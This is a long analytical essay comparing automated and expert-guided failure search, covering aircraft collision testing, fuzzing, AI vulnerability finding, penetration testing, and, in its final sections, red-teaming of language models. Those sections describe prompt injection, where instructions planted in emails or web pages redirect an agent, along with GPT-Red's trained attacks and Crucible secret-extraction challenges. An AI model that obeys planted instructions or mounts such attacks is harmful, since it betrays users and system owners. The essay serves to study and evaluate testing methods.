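Most guided searches have this problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that searches for a failing sequence tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. The reward in adaptive stress testing encourages this, because once the program has caused a near collision, it gets no extra reward for causing a different kind. It therefore uses its remaining runs to make the first one more likely. Each of Lee and colleagues' searches began from a fixed starting position, so the variety in their results probably came mostly from differences between those positions.

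*RADIUM* (2024) warns that if engineers retrain a system on a set of failures that overrepresents some cases, the system will adapt too closely to those cases and become less robust.

Delecki and colleagues try to learn a *q* that covers all the failures. Their program gives *q* a higher score for making the sampled failures more probable, so *q* scores poorly if it leaves some of them out. In one example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or right, and the method learned to produce both failures. But the method can adjust *q* only to failures it has sampled, so it could still miss a failure far from all the others.

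Researchers have continued this work. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly changes an example and accepts or rejects each change, so that over a long run it visits failures in proportion to their probability. *Triggering the Inevitable* (2026), a Princeton thesis, deals with robot failures as rare as one in 100 million runs. It criticizes existing searches because they can use information about a failure to adjust their settings but not their basic strategy.

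In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) map the region of starting conditions that lead to failure. Their program runs some trials, predicts which other conditions will lead to failure, and concentrates on those where its predictions are least certain. It also picks some conditions at random so that the search doesn't stay in one area. Finally, it draws a boundary around the predicted failures and samples partly from inside the boundary and partly from the original distribution.

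The mixture protects the estimate from failures outside the boundary. If half the samples come from the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above 2, so the researchers can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability even though a program steered the trials. When *n* trials from an even mixture produce no failures, their formula gives a 95% bound of about 17/*n*, which is looser than the 3/*n* from random testing. A steered search is therefore a poor way to show that a system has no failures, but it does better when failures exist. In a test with a simulated car that had to brake behind another, the new bound approached the true failure rate much faster than the standard one as the number of runs grew.

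### What the experts put into the search

People chose which encounters the automated search for failures in ACAS X could explore. Analysts built the model of two-aircraft encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For three-aircraft encounters, researchers placed the aircraft evenly around a circle and drew their speeds and altitudes from ranges chosen in advance, so the apparent likelihood of a three-aircraft failure depends heavily on those choices. Katz and colleagues note that testers must also rely on expert knowledge for new types of aircraft, because there is too little flight data.

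Experts also decided how the simulated pilots behaved. Every pilot obeyed every advisory perfectly after a fixed delay, so the program could not have found the failure that occurred over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Two aircraft collided there after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

Experts also decide what counts as a failure. The limits of 100 and 500 feet come from the typical size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for drones. The program counted only near collisions as failures, so it would not have flagged ACAS X for constantly distracting pilots with needless alerts.

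People then had to interpret the results. Lee and colleagues judged many of the near collisions to be extremely unlikely in real operations. They thought sudden dives towards another aircraft were even rarer than their model predicted, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left these warnings out. This is sensible, but it means experts overrode the probabilities that were supposed to guide the search.

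Katz and colleagues describe a nine-month evaluation in which pilots flew with ACAS X across the United States. The flights showed that the developers needed to change the early traffic warnings and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft. Lee and colleagues' search could not have found either problem, because its simulator had no traffic warnings and gave ACAS X perfect sensor readings.

### Does expert guidance bias the test?

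Experts can also guide the sampling by making the simulator favor scenarios they consider dangerous. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, object that this introduces "expert" bias and jeopardizes independent testing. In their slides on the same work, they add that "engineering" scenarios can violate the principles of independent verification, in which people other than the developers check a system. If a designer and a tester share an idea of what is dangerous, they will probably overlook the same failures. Lipkis and Agogino would instead have a program learn where the failures are, build *q* from what it learns, and use importance sampling to correct the estimate.

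In theory, importance sampling corrects for an expert's choice of *q* as well as for a program's, as long as every failure remains possible under *q*. But the climb example supports Lipkis and Agogino, because in practice an expert who worried only about climbs would almost certainly miss the other failure and report a rate that was much too low.

But a program that chooses its own samples still searches within a simulator that experts built, using their encounter model and their definition of failure. For ACAS X, some of the same people were also involved at every stage. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped develop both ACAS X and the model of two-aircraft encounters, and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on both, as well as on adaptive stress testing. This overlap brought a great deal of knowledge to the search, but it also meant that one mistaken belief about how pilots fly could affect both the design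 and the test. Using an encounter model from a separate team would probably make the test more independent than finding a better way to sample from the same model. According to Katz and colleagues, other groups often do evaluate collision avoidance systems independently, and the standards committees discuss their findings.

### Tree search on language models

Researchers have since used tree search to find questions that language models answer wrongly, much as it was used to find aircraft encounters that lead to near collisions. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for groups of related errors instead of the single most likely error.

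Their system, ProbeLLM, starts with questions from existing benchmarks. Another language model writes new questions and uses web search and computer code to establish the correct answers. For each new question, ProbeLLM chooses between two strategies. In the "macro" strategy, it shows the question writer a sample of the topics covered so far and prompts it for something different. In the "micro" strategy, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the error happens again. The rule for choosing which question to build on resembles the one in adaptive stress testing, but it favors questions whose variants the target often gets wrong, regardless of how likely a user is to ask them.

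ProbeLLM then uses a language model to describe what went wrong in each answer, and a clustering program to group errors in which both the question and the mistake are similar. For each group, the language model reads a few typical errors and some borderline ones, and writes a description of the failure mode. Each borderline error is paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly, which helps to show where the failure mode ends.

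Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. For four of them, they compared the number of groups with the number they got from errors on the original benchmarks:

| Target | Groups from benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

For Llama, the groups contained about 240 errors in both cases, so a larger number of errors doesn't explain the difference. But the clustering program also considers a question's subject, so it might put the same arithmetic mistake into two groups if one question is about physics and the other about finance. An engineer who could fix both with the same training would count them as one failure mode. For the five models with published figures, the clustering also left out a third to a half of the errors, which could be isolated mistakes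 or the first signs of other failure modes.

ProbeLLM accepts only questions with answers that it can check, so it can't look for problems such as bad advice in a long conversation. It costs less than ten cents per test question on average. Huang and colleagues also used the errors it found to retrain two models. The models improved on similar questions with up to 150 or 200 training examples, then got slightly worse with more. The researchers suspect that the extra examples repeated too many of the same errors, which is the problem that *RADIUM* warned about.

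## Random input testing of open-source software

In fuzzing, a program generates random or deliberately malformed inputs and runs the target software on each of them. Testing a video player this way takes much less computation than testing a language model or a simulated pair of aircraft. One computer can open hundreds or thousands of altered video files a second and record which ones crash the player. Fuzzing runs the real software, so it doesn't depend on a simulator as the rover and aircraft studies did. Experts have also spent years reading some of the same software, so there are known flaws that one approach found after the other had missed them.

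### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The most widely used fuzzers repeat four steps:

1. Pick an input from a collection, which at first holds a few ordinary files.
2. Mutate it by changing, deleting or copying bytes at random.
3. Run the target on the result.
4. Keep the new input if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discard it.

The last step turns random testing into a guided search. Suppose a program reads a file only if it begins with four particular bytes. A random file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it further. It needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total, plus the mutations that change other parts of the file.

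The compiler adds a marker to each branch of the program so that the fuzzer can detect which code ran. Fuzzing is therefore not quite black-box testing. Coverage is the share of the code that has run.

In random input testing, a failure usually means a crash. Many memory errors do no visible harm at first, so testers add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. A program that runs but produces the wrong output, such as a video player that shows the wrong colors, will normally pass.

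People still have to choose the starting files and write a harness, a short program that passes each input to the part of the software being tested. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) identifies the many hours of preparation as the method's only drawback and describes a system in which a language model supervises that work.

The largest public example is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, by May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that it now covers more than 1,300 projects.

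Some of those bugs were in software that experts had already examined. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes two related image-processing programs that researchers had widely audited and fuzzed. One researcher had written that no trivial fuzzing bugs remained in ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz found security problems in each program within hours of the program being added to it, and more than 425 in total.

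### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

After a week without a crash, a tester would like to know how much behavior the fuzzer has yet to see. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology, as did the estimate for the two London hospital teams, but this one needs only a single list. Each input is an animal that the fuzzer has caught, and its species is the path it took through the program. If *f*₁ species have turned up exactly once in *n* tests, then

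chance that the next test reveals a new species ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

This is because any of the *n* tests could have come last, and the last test discovers a new path only if no other test has taken the same path. That is true of exactly *f*₁ of the tests. If a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and six paths have occurred once each, the chance that the next input finds a new path is about 6 in 10,000, so the next new path should take around 1,700 more inputs.

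Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to open images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Böhme counted a crash as part of a species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. This limit applies only to inputs that AFL generates, because an attacker who has worked out which file triggers a flaw can supply that file directly.

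The number of paths seen exactly twice, *f*₂, gives an estimate of how many paths exist in total:

total ≈ paths found + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the same formula gave about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The first estimate was therefore probably about 18% too high, and the second was lower than the number of paths AFL went on to find.

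One reason for such errors is that the formulas assume the odds stay the same from test to test, while a fuzzer changes them whenever it keeps a new input. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteen-minute mark, but it had covered 83.3% by then.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research showing that existing estimates for fuzzers of this kind significantly understate the remaining risk. It is also unclear how reliable coverage estimates are, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess this.

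Böhme acknowledges that even a perfect estimate would cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its starting files and mutations. The estimate also would not cover code that the harness never calls.

### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, running it on more machines helps much less than one might expect. They ran the fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 programs, 263 of them from OSS-Fuzz, for a total of more than four years of computing time. Finding each additional bug, or covering each additional piece of code, required multiplying the number of machines rather than adding a fixed number.

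For example, suppose a program has ten bugs. One input in a million triggers the first, one in two million triggers the second, and each later bug is half as likely as the one before. At a million inputs an hour, the fuzzer needs about an hour on average to hit the first bug and 512 hours to hit the tenth. An eleventh would take 1,024 hours. But someone with 512 machines could find the tenth again in about an hour.

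Böhme and Falk apply their rule to an imaginary case in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more bugs. An attacker who wants to find another five would then need 250 million machines. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with five million machines, twice Google's number, finds even one bug at 15% or less. That seems too low, because if each hundredfold increase in machines yields five bugs, each doubling should yield about 0.75 bugs on average. The 15% figure would be right if a hundredfold increase yielded only one bug.

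The researchers simulated thousands of machines rather than running them, by dividing the discovery times from ordinary runs to imitate faster runs. Their other result, that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, therefore follows from an assumption. Real machines also have to share their discoveries. In a preliminary test, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share inputs did little better than 32 unguided ones.

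The claim that the effort needed for new discoveries grows exponentially is better supported, because it is based on how discoveries slowed during real runs. It would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally easy to find. With AFL, the effort grew faster than exponentially for three of six programs, and coverage jumped unexpectedly for one of the others.

The rule also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Several security researchers told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer can find flaws that more machines cannot, for example by generating inputs that follow the grammar of a file format. The 425 flaws in ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick support this view, since they turned up after earlier fuzzing had apparently stopped finding new ones.

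### Why running a line does not fully test it

A fuzzer may run every line of a program and still miss serious flaws. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number in the user's request. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without a crash, but the function fails if the number is exactly 4,312. If every 32-bit value were equally likely, 1,910 runs would have less than a one in two million chance of including 4,312.

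Whether a line fails depends on the state in which it runs, meaning the values of all the variables at that moment. Two runs can cover the same branches in a different order and leave the program in different states. A coverage-guided fuzzer mostly ignores these differences. For example, if an input with the value 4,311 reaches no new code, the fuzzer discards it, even if it is one step from a crash.

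A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, shows the same problem in real software. The library was already in OSS-Fuzz by May 2017, when Google (2017) reported 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another flaw, which Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found by reading the code. A reorganization of the code in 2010 had turned a mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability.

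FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records in a table which slice each part of the frame belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice". The slice counter can go higher than the table allows for, but real video has only a handful of slices per frame. In a frame with tens of thousands, a real slice would eventually get the number that means "no slice", and FFmpeg would write to the wrong part of memory. This is a small emergent failure, because the table and the counter each work well enough alone.

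According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic doesn't name the tools or explain the count, but the claim is plausible because a frame with 5,000 slices runs much the same code as one with 500, so a fuzzer is unlikely to keep it and add more slices. FFmpeg's developers have fixed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues considered it hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

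Human experts have found similar flaws. Kevin Backhouse of GitHub found one in Poppler, a PDF display library that had 16 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz and about 60% coverage. This flaw also involved a counter that could exceed its limit, after about 4.3 billion increases. Demonstrating it took 12 hours, whereas a fuzzer typically runs each input for 1 to 10 milliseconds. GitHub doesn't explain how Backhouse found the flaw, but ordinary fuzzing almost certainly could not have found it.

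Other old flaws survive because fuzzers never run the code that contains them. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GStreamer had only two harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether people notice states that fuzzers miss, but it shows that a project can look well tested after years of fuzzing even if most of its code was never run.

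GitHub recommends getting coverage above 90% and then also using the values of variables to guide the fuzzer. The tester divides a variable's range into bands, and the fuzzer treats an input that reaches a new band as new. Doing this for every variable would produce far too many combinations, so somebody has to choose which variables matter. GitHub says this choice depends mostly on experience, so the automated search includes a small amount of expert analysis.

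Language models can increase coverage by writing harnesses. Google (2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found using harnesses written or improved by a model. One was in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. SC Media reports that this flaw had gone unnoticed for 20 years despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The model helped by letting the fuzzer test more of the code, not by reading the code and spotting the flaw itself.

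### When a model reads the code

Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview more as they would a human reviewer. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. If the guess was wrong, it could try another.

The researchers repeated this many times. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the most promising. A final copy screened the reports for real but trivial bugs.

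This procedure combines elements of both families of methods. The choice of where to look comes from something like expert judgment, while the number of attempts and the test for failure come from automated search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities besides the old one. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

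Reading code also changes the odds of finding each flaw. Random mutation may need billions of attempts to expose a mismatch between a table and a counter, but a careful reader can see it without running anything. The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk describe for random testing therefore doesn't predict how much effort a model will need to find its next flaw. A model's effort may also rise steeply once it has found the easy flaws, but nobody seems to have measured this.

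Other results suggest that fuzzing had missed many bugs. Anthropic tested its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, more than twice as many as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Google engineers used Gemini to look for flaws in the Chrome browser, and it found one that had been there for more than 13 years. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that two Chrome releases in 2026 fixed more security bugs than the previous 23 combined. The 1,072 in the title is the number of bugs fixed, though, and some may have come from sources other than Google's AI.

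None of this measures what share of existing flaws the model finds. Carlini and colleagues picked the FFmpeg flaw as an example partly because fuzzers had missed it. A fair comparison would also count flaws that fuzzers found and the model missed. Researchers could take the bugs OSS-Fuzz found in a program and count how many a model reports when given a version from before their discovery. But the model may have read about those bugs in training. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to test on unknown flaws, which the model cannot have memorized, but there is no complete list of these to count against.

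The same problem weakens some apparent confirmations. The researcher tosanjay, who studied the FFmpeg flaw, reports that several teams soon rediscovered it with other AI tools that read the source code. This shows that Mythos Preview was not the only system able to recognize the flaw. But those teams knew the flaw existed and roughly where it was, which made their task much easier than searching a whole library.

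Böhme's *f*₁ / *n* does not carry over directly either. Each copy of the model works on a different file, so most flaws will turn up only once by design. A tester could run many copies on the same file and count how often each flaw recurs. But the copies could share blind spots, as the London hospital teams could, so the estimate might still be too low.

Cost is another reason to keep fuzzing. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, argue that most projects cannot afford to have a leading model scan a large codebase continuously. Continuous scanning matters because software keeps changing, and OSS-Fuzz often catches a new bug within hours of the change that introduced it. Kilian and Ingram work on security at Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, but their point about cost is consistent with the prices Anthropic reports.

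### False alarms and the work of fixing

A fuzzer's report includes an input that crashes the program, so a developer can easily check it. Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's false alarm rate near zero. They say the rate is often high for AI agents working alone, but give no figures for the agents. Fuzzing can still give misleading results if the harness is faulty. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes four checks that each AI-written harness must pass before the team trusts its crashes. One is that the harness calls the library's functions in the required order.

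A model can use the same crash test. Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms among the memory errors that AddressSanitizer confirmed. Many other flaws, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, cause no crash, so someone has to judge whether a report of one is correct.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

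| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid, so the rate of false alarms was low. But "valid" includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritizes findings that seem serious, so the rate may differ for the large majority that no firm has reviewed. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without this outside check, in some cases because they had asked for them.

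The models are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. If each report took equally long, a maintainer who handled them in the model's order would spend more than a third of the time on problems rated too high.

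Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average. By November, known fixes covered only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, although some reports were recent and Anthropic may not know of every fix.

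Since July 2026, Google's OSS-Fuzz has passed some of its crashes to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a fix to send with the report. The system checks that the fix stops the crash and that the program still passes its other tests. During the trial period, Google engineers also review each fix before a maintainer sees it, so the method still depends on scarce expert time.

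## Human and AI testers given the same security tasks

A person given the same instructions and the same number of hours might also have found the flaw in FFmpeg that a language model found after people had missed it for 16 years. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents carry out penetration tests on the same live network. In a penetration test, the owner of a system authorizes people to break into it and report its weaknesses.

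### Ten professionals and one university network

The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and had about 8,000 machines. The researchers used it as it was, so nobody knew how many flaws it contained. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and could work for up to ten hours.

In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, one language model supervises and assigns tasks to others, which can work in parallel. A separate step tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated several models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The researchers also tried six existing agents. Two refused the task and one got stuck early, so these three found nothing.

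Each valid finding earned between 1 point (for information only) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them all. A critical flaw with 2 points for detection and 8 for exploitation was therefore worth 18 points if the tester exploited it and 8.4 if not. These are some of the results:

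| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, an existing agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
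| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models outscored nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since that version ranks second or third by valid findings, severity or complexity. The formula mattered more for the third professional, who had the highest severity total but apparently confirmed most flaws without exploiting them.

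ARTEMIS raised far more false alarms than the professionals. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were false and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a device when the device had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

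The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at about $60. Lin and colleagues emphasize the $18 hourly cost of another version, which used only GPT-5 and did better than only half of the professionals. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every run or the university employee who monitored the network for problems.

The professionals' work may also have contributed to the second-place result. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues write that they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing an agent's work with that of one high-scoring participant. If that version came second, it benefited from a human's experience on the same network, and none of the other participants could study that experience.

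### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could take control of certain Windows computers through a web page that required no password. ARTEMIS missed this because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. It looked up known problems with the product online, reported some less serious configuration errors and moved on.

Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but current browsers would not load its page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in through the command line.

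The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty is recognizing that something might be a flaw, and that it can usually do the technical work. This is plausible, but they tried each level only once per flaw, and even the most detailed hints led it to only three of the four.

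Most of the flaws were weaknesses in a single machine, such as a default password or outdated software, so the study provides little evidence about emergent failures. A professional found one exception, where people had reused login details on several systems. Each system worked as intended, but a break-in at one could give access to the others. ARTEMIS reported a similar problem, which the researchers judged invalid. They also noticed that the best professionals often used one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on. A tester who moves on after each finding will probably miss failures that involve several machines.

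The professionals' lists overlapped very little. Their 69 valid reports covered 49 different flaws. The Windows flaw and the server flaw account for 14 of those reports, which leaves 55 for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws were each reported by only one person. The formula that Böhme uses for fuzzers, *f*₁ / *n*, then gives 39 / 69, or a 57% chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw. This is a rough estimate, because people don't pick flaws at random, but it suggests that neither the professionals nor ARTEMIS came close to finding every flaw.

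Lin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The test was shorter than the usual one or two weeks, which probably favored an agent that can pursue several leads at once. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The sample was too small for meaningful significance tests, so a different ten professionals might have produced a different ranking. The agents used models from 2025, and newer models may not share ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces.

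### 84% against 13%

Other trials have compared how well people and programs attack language models. Many involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows it instead of the user's request.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find such attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a contest between GPT-Red and a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. GPT-Red can try an attack on its target, look at the response and revise the attack before submitting it.

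OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's copy of a public competition and differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people in the competition made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds and received the fewest attempts of any model. Participants could also switch between models and scenarios as they liked, so nobody had to try every scenario on GPT-5.1. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so more attempts on GPT-5.1 would probably have produced more successes.

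The 13% is probably the share of individual human attacks that worked, since Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate and describe a dataset of attacks that people had written. Some of those attacks may have been aimed at other models. The 13% doesn't seem to be the share of scenarios in which people succeeded at least once, unless OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or stricter judging. By that measure, people succeeded in 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, the model that held up best in the competition, so they must have done at least as well against GPT-5.1.

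GPT-Red, by contrast, could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. These tests sometimes gave it a full record of what the target did and the probability the target assigned to each word. It had probably also trained against GPT-5.1, since its training used a range of OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target. It did much better with access to the target. So part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to try again, which the competitors could also do. GPT-Red is probably still the stronger attacker on these scenarios, but the comparison of 84% with 13% exaggerates its lead. A fairer test would give people and GPT-Red the same number of attempts on each scenario and count the scenarios in which each succeeded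 at least once.

Anthropic has announced a similar result for its Claude-based system, Anvil, which did better than human testers in several tests, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything and people may find kinds of attack it doesn't consider. Human testing has continued. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the same competition up to August 2026 and describes a new public contest with large prizes that several AI companies are sponsoring.

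New rounds are useful because old attacks lose their value as a test. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red, withstood every human attack in the 2025 dataset once the researchers had corrected one grading error. Testing with those attacks alone would have revealed no weaknesses, yet GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts on the competition's scenarios.

### Who chooses to automate

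*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage for automation on Crucible, a website of challenges in which people attack language models, usually to get them to reveal a secret. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made about 214,000 attempts at 30 challenges. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand.

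These users chose whether to write a program, and those who did were probably more skilled and more determined on average than those who didn't. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. Many of the manual users were presumably casual visitors who tried a few ideas and left.

The definitions add to the problem. The researchers had no record of who had used a program, so they inferred it from behavior. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these labels and had language models check the likely cases. The classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests, so persistence helped determine who counted as automated. Someone who gave up after five attempts counted as a manual failure, even if a program would have failed just as quickly.

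Mulla and colleagues also suggest that users automate harder challenges more often, which might distort the comparison. Their figures for individual challenges imply that manual users would have solved about 48% if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users and kept their own success rate on each one. The choice of challenges therefore explains almost none of the gap, though differences in skill and effort could still explain much of it.

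The researchers recommend that people think of promising attacks and then use programs to try variations. The advice is sensible, but their data don't clearly support it. Users who used only programs on a challenge solved it 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed programs and manual attempts. The gap doesn't show that human input lowered the success rate, because many people may have written a program only after failing by hand.

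To measure the effect of automation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without a program and give both groups the same number of hours. They could also limit the number of attempts in a second test to see which group chooses its attempts better. The first test would be more useful to a company with a fixed budget.

### Many attacks, few weaknesses

Like the search for aircraft collisions, an attacking program that earns a reward for each success tends to repeat whatever worked before.

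OpenAI has worked on this problem since at least 2024, when Beutel, Xiao and colleagues published *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to propose a wide range of goals, along with ways to judge whether an attack had achieved them. They then trained a second model to attack, giving it a higher reward when an attack differed from its earlier ones.

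The variety in GPT-Red's attacks comes mainly from the defenders OpenAI trains it against. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, including some that were very good at resisting different kinds of attack. No single attack worked well on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. The defenders also kept learning, so an attack that worked early in training could stop working later.

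As evidence, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders that did not learn, then tried the attacks that succeeded against each one on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. But it could have done that by repeating a different attack for each defender. Wallace and colleagues rely on reading examples to judge how varied GPT-Red's attacks on a single target are, and they don't count how many distinct weaknesses the attacks reveal.

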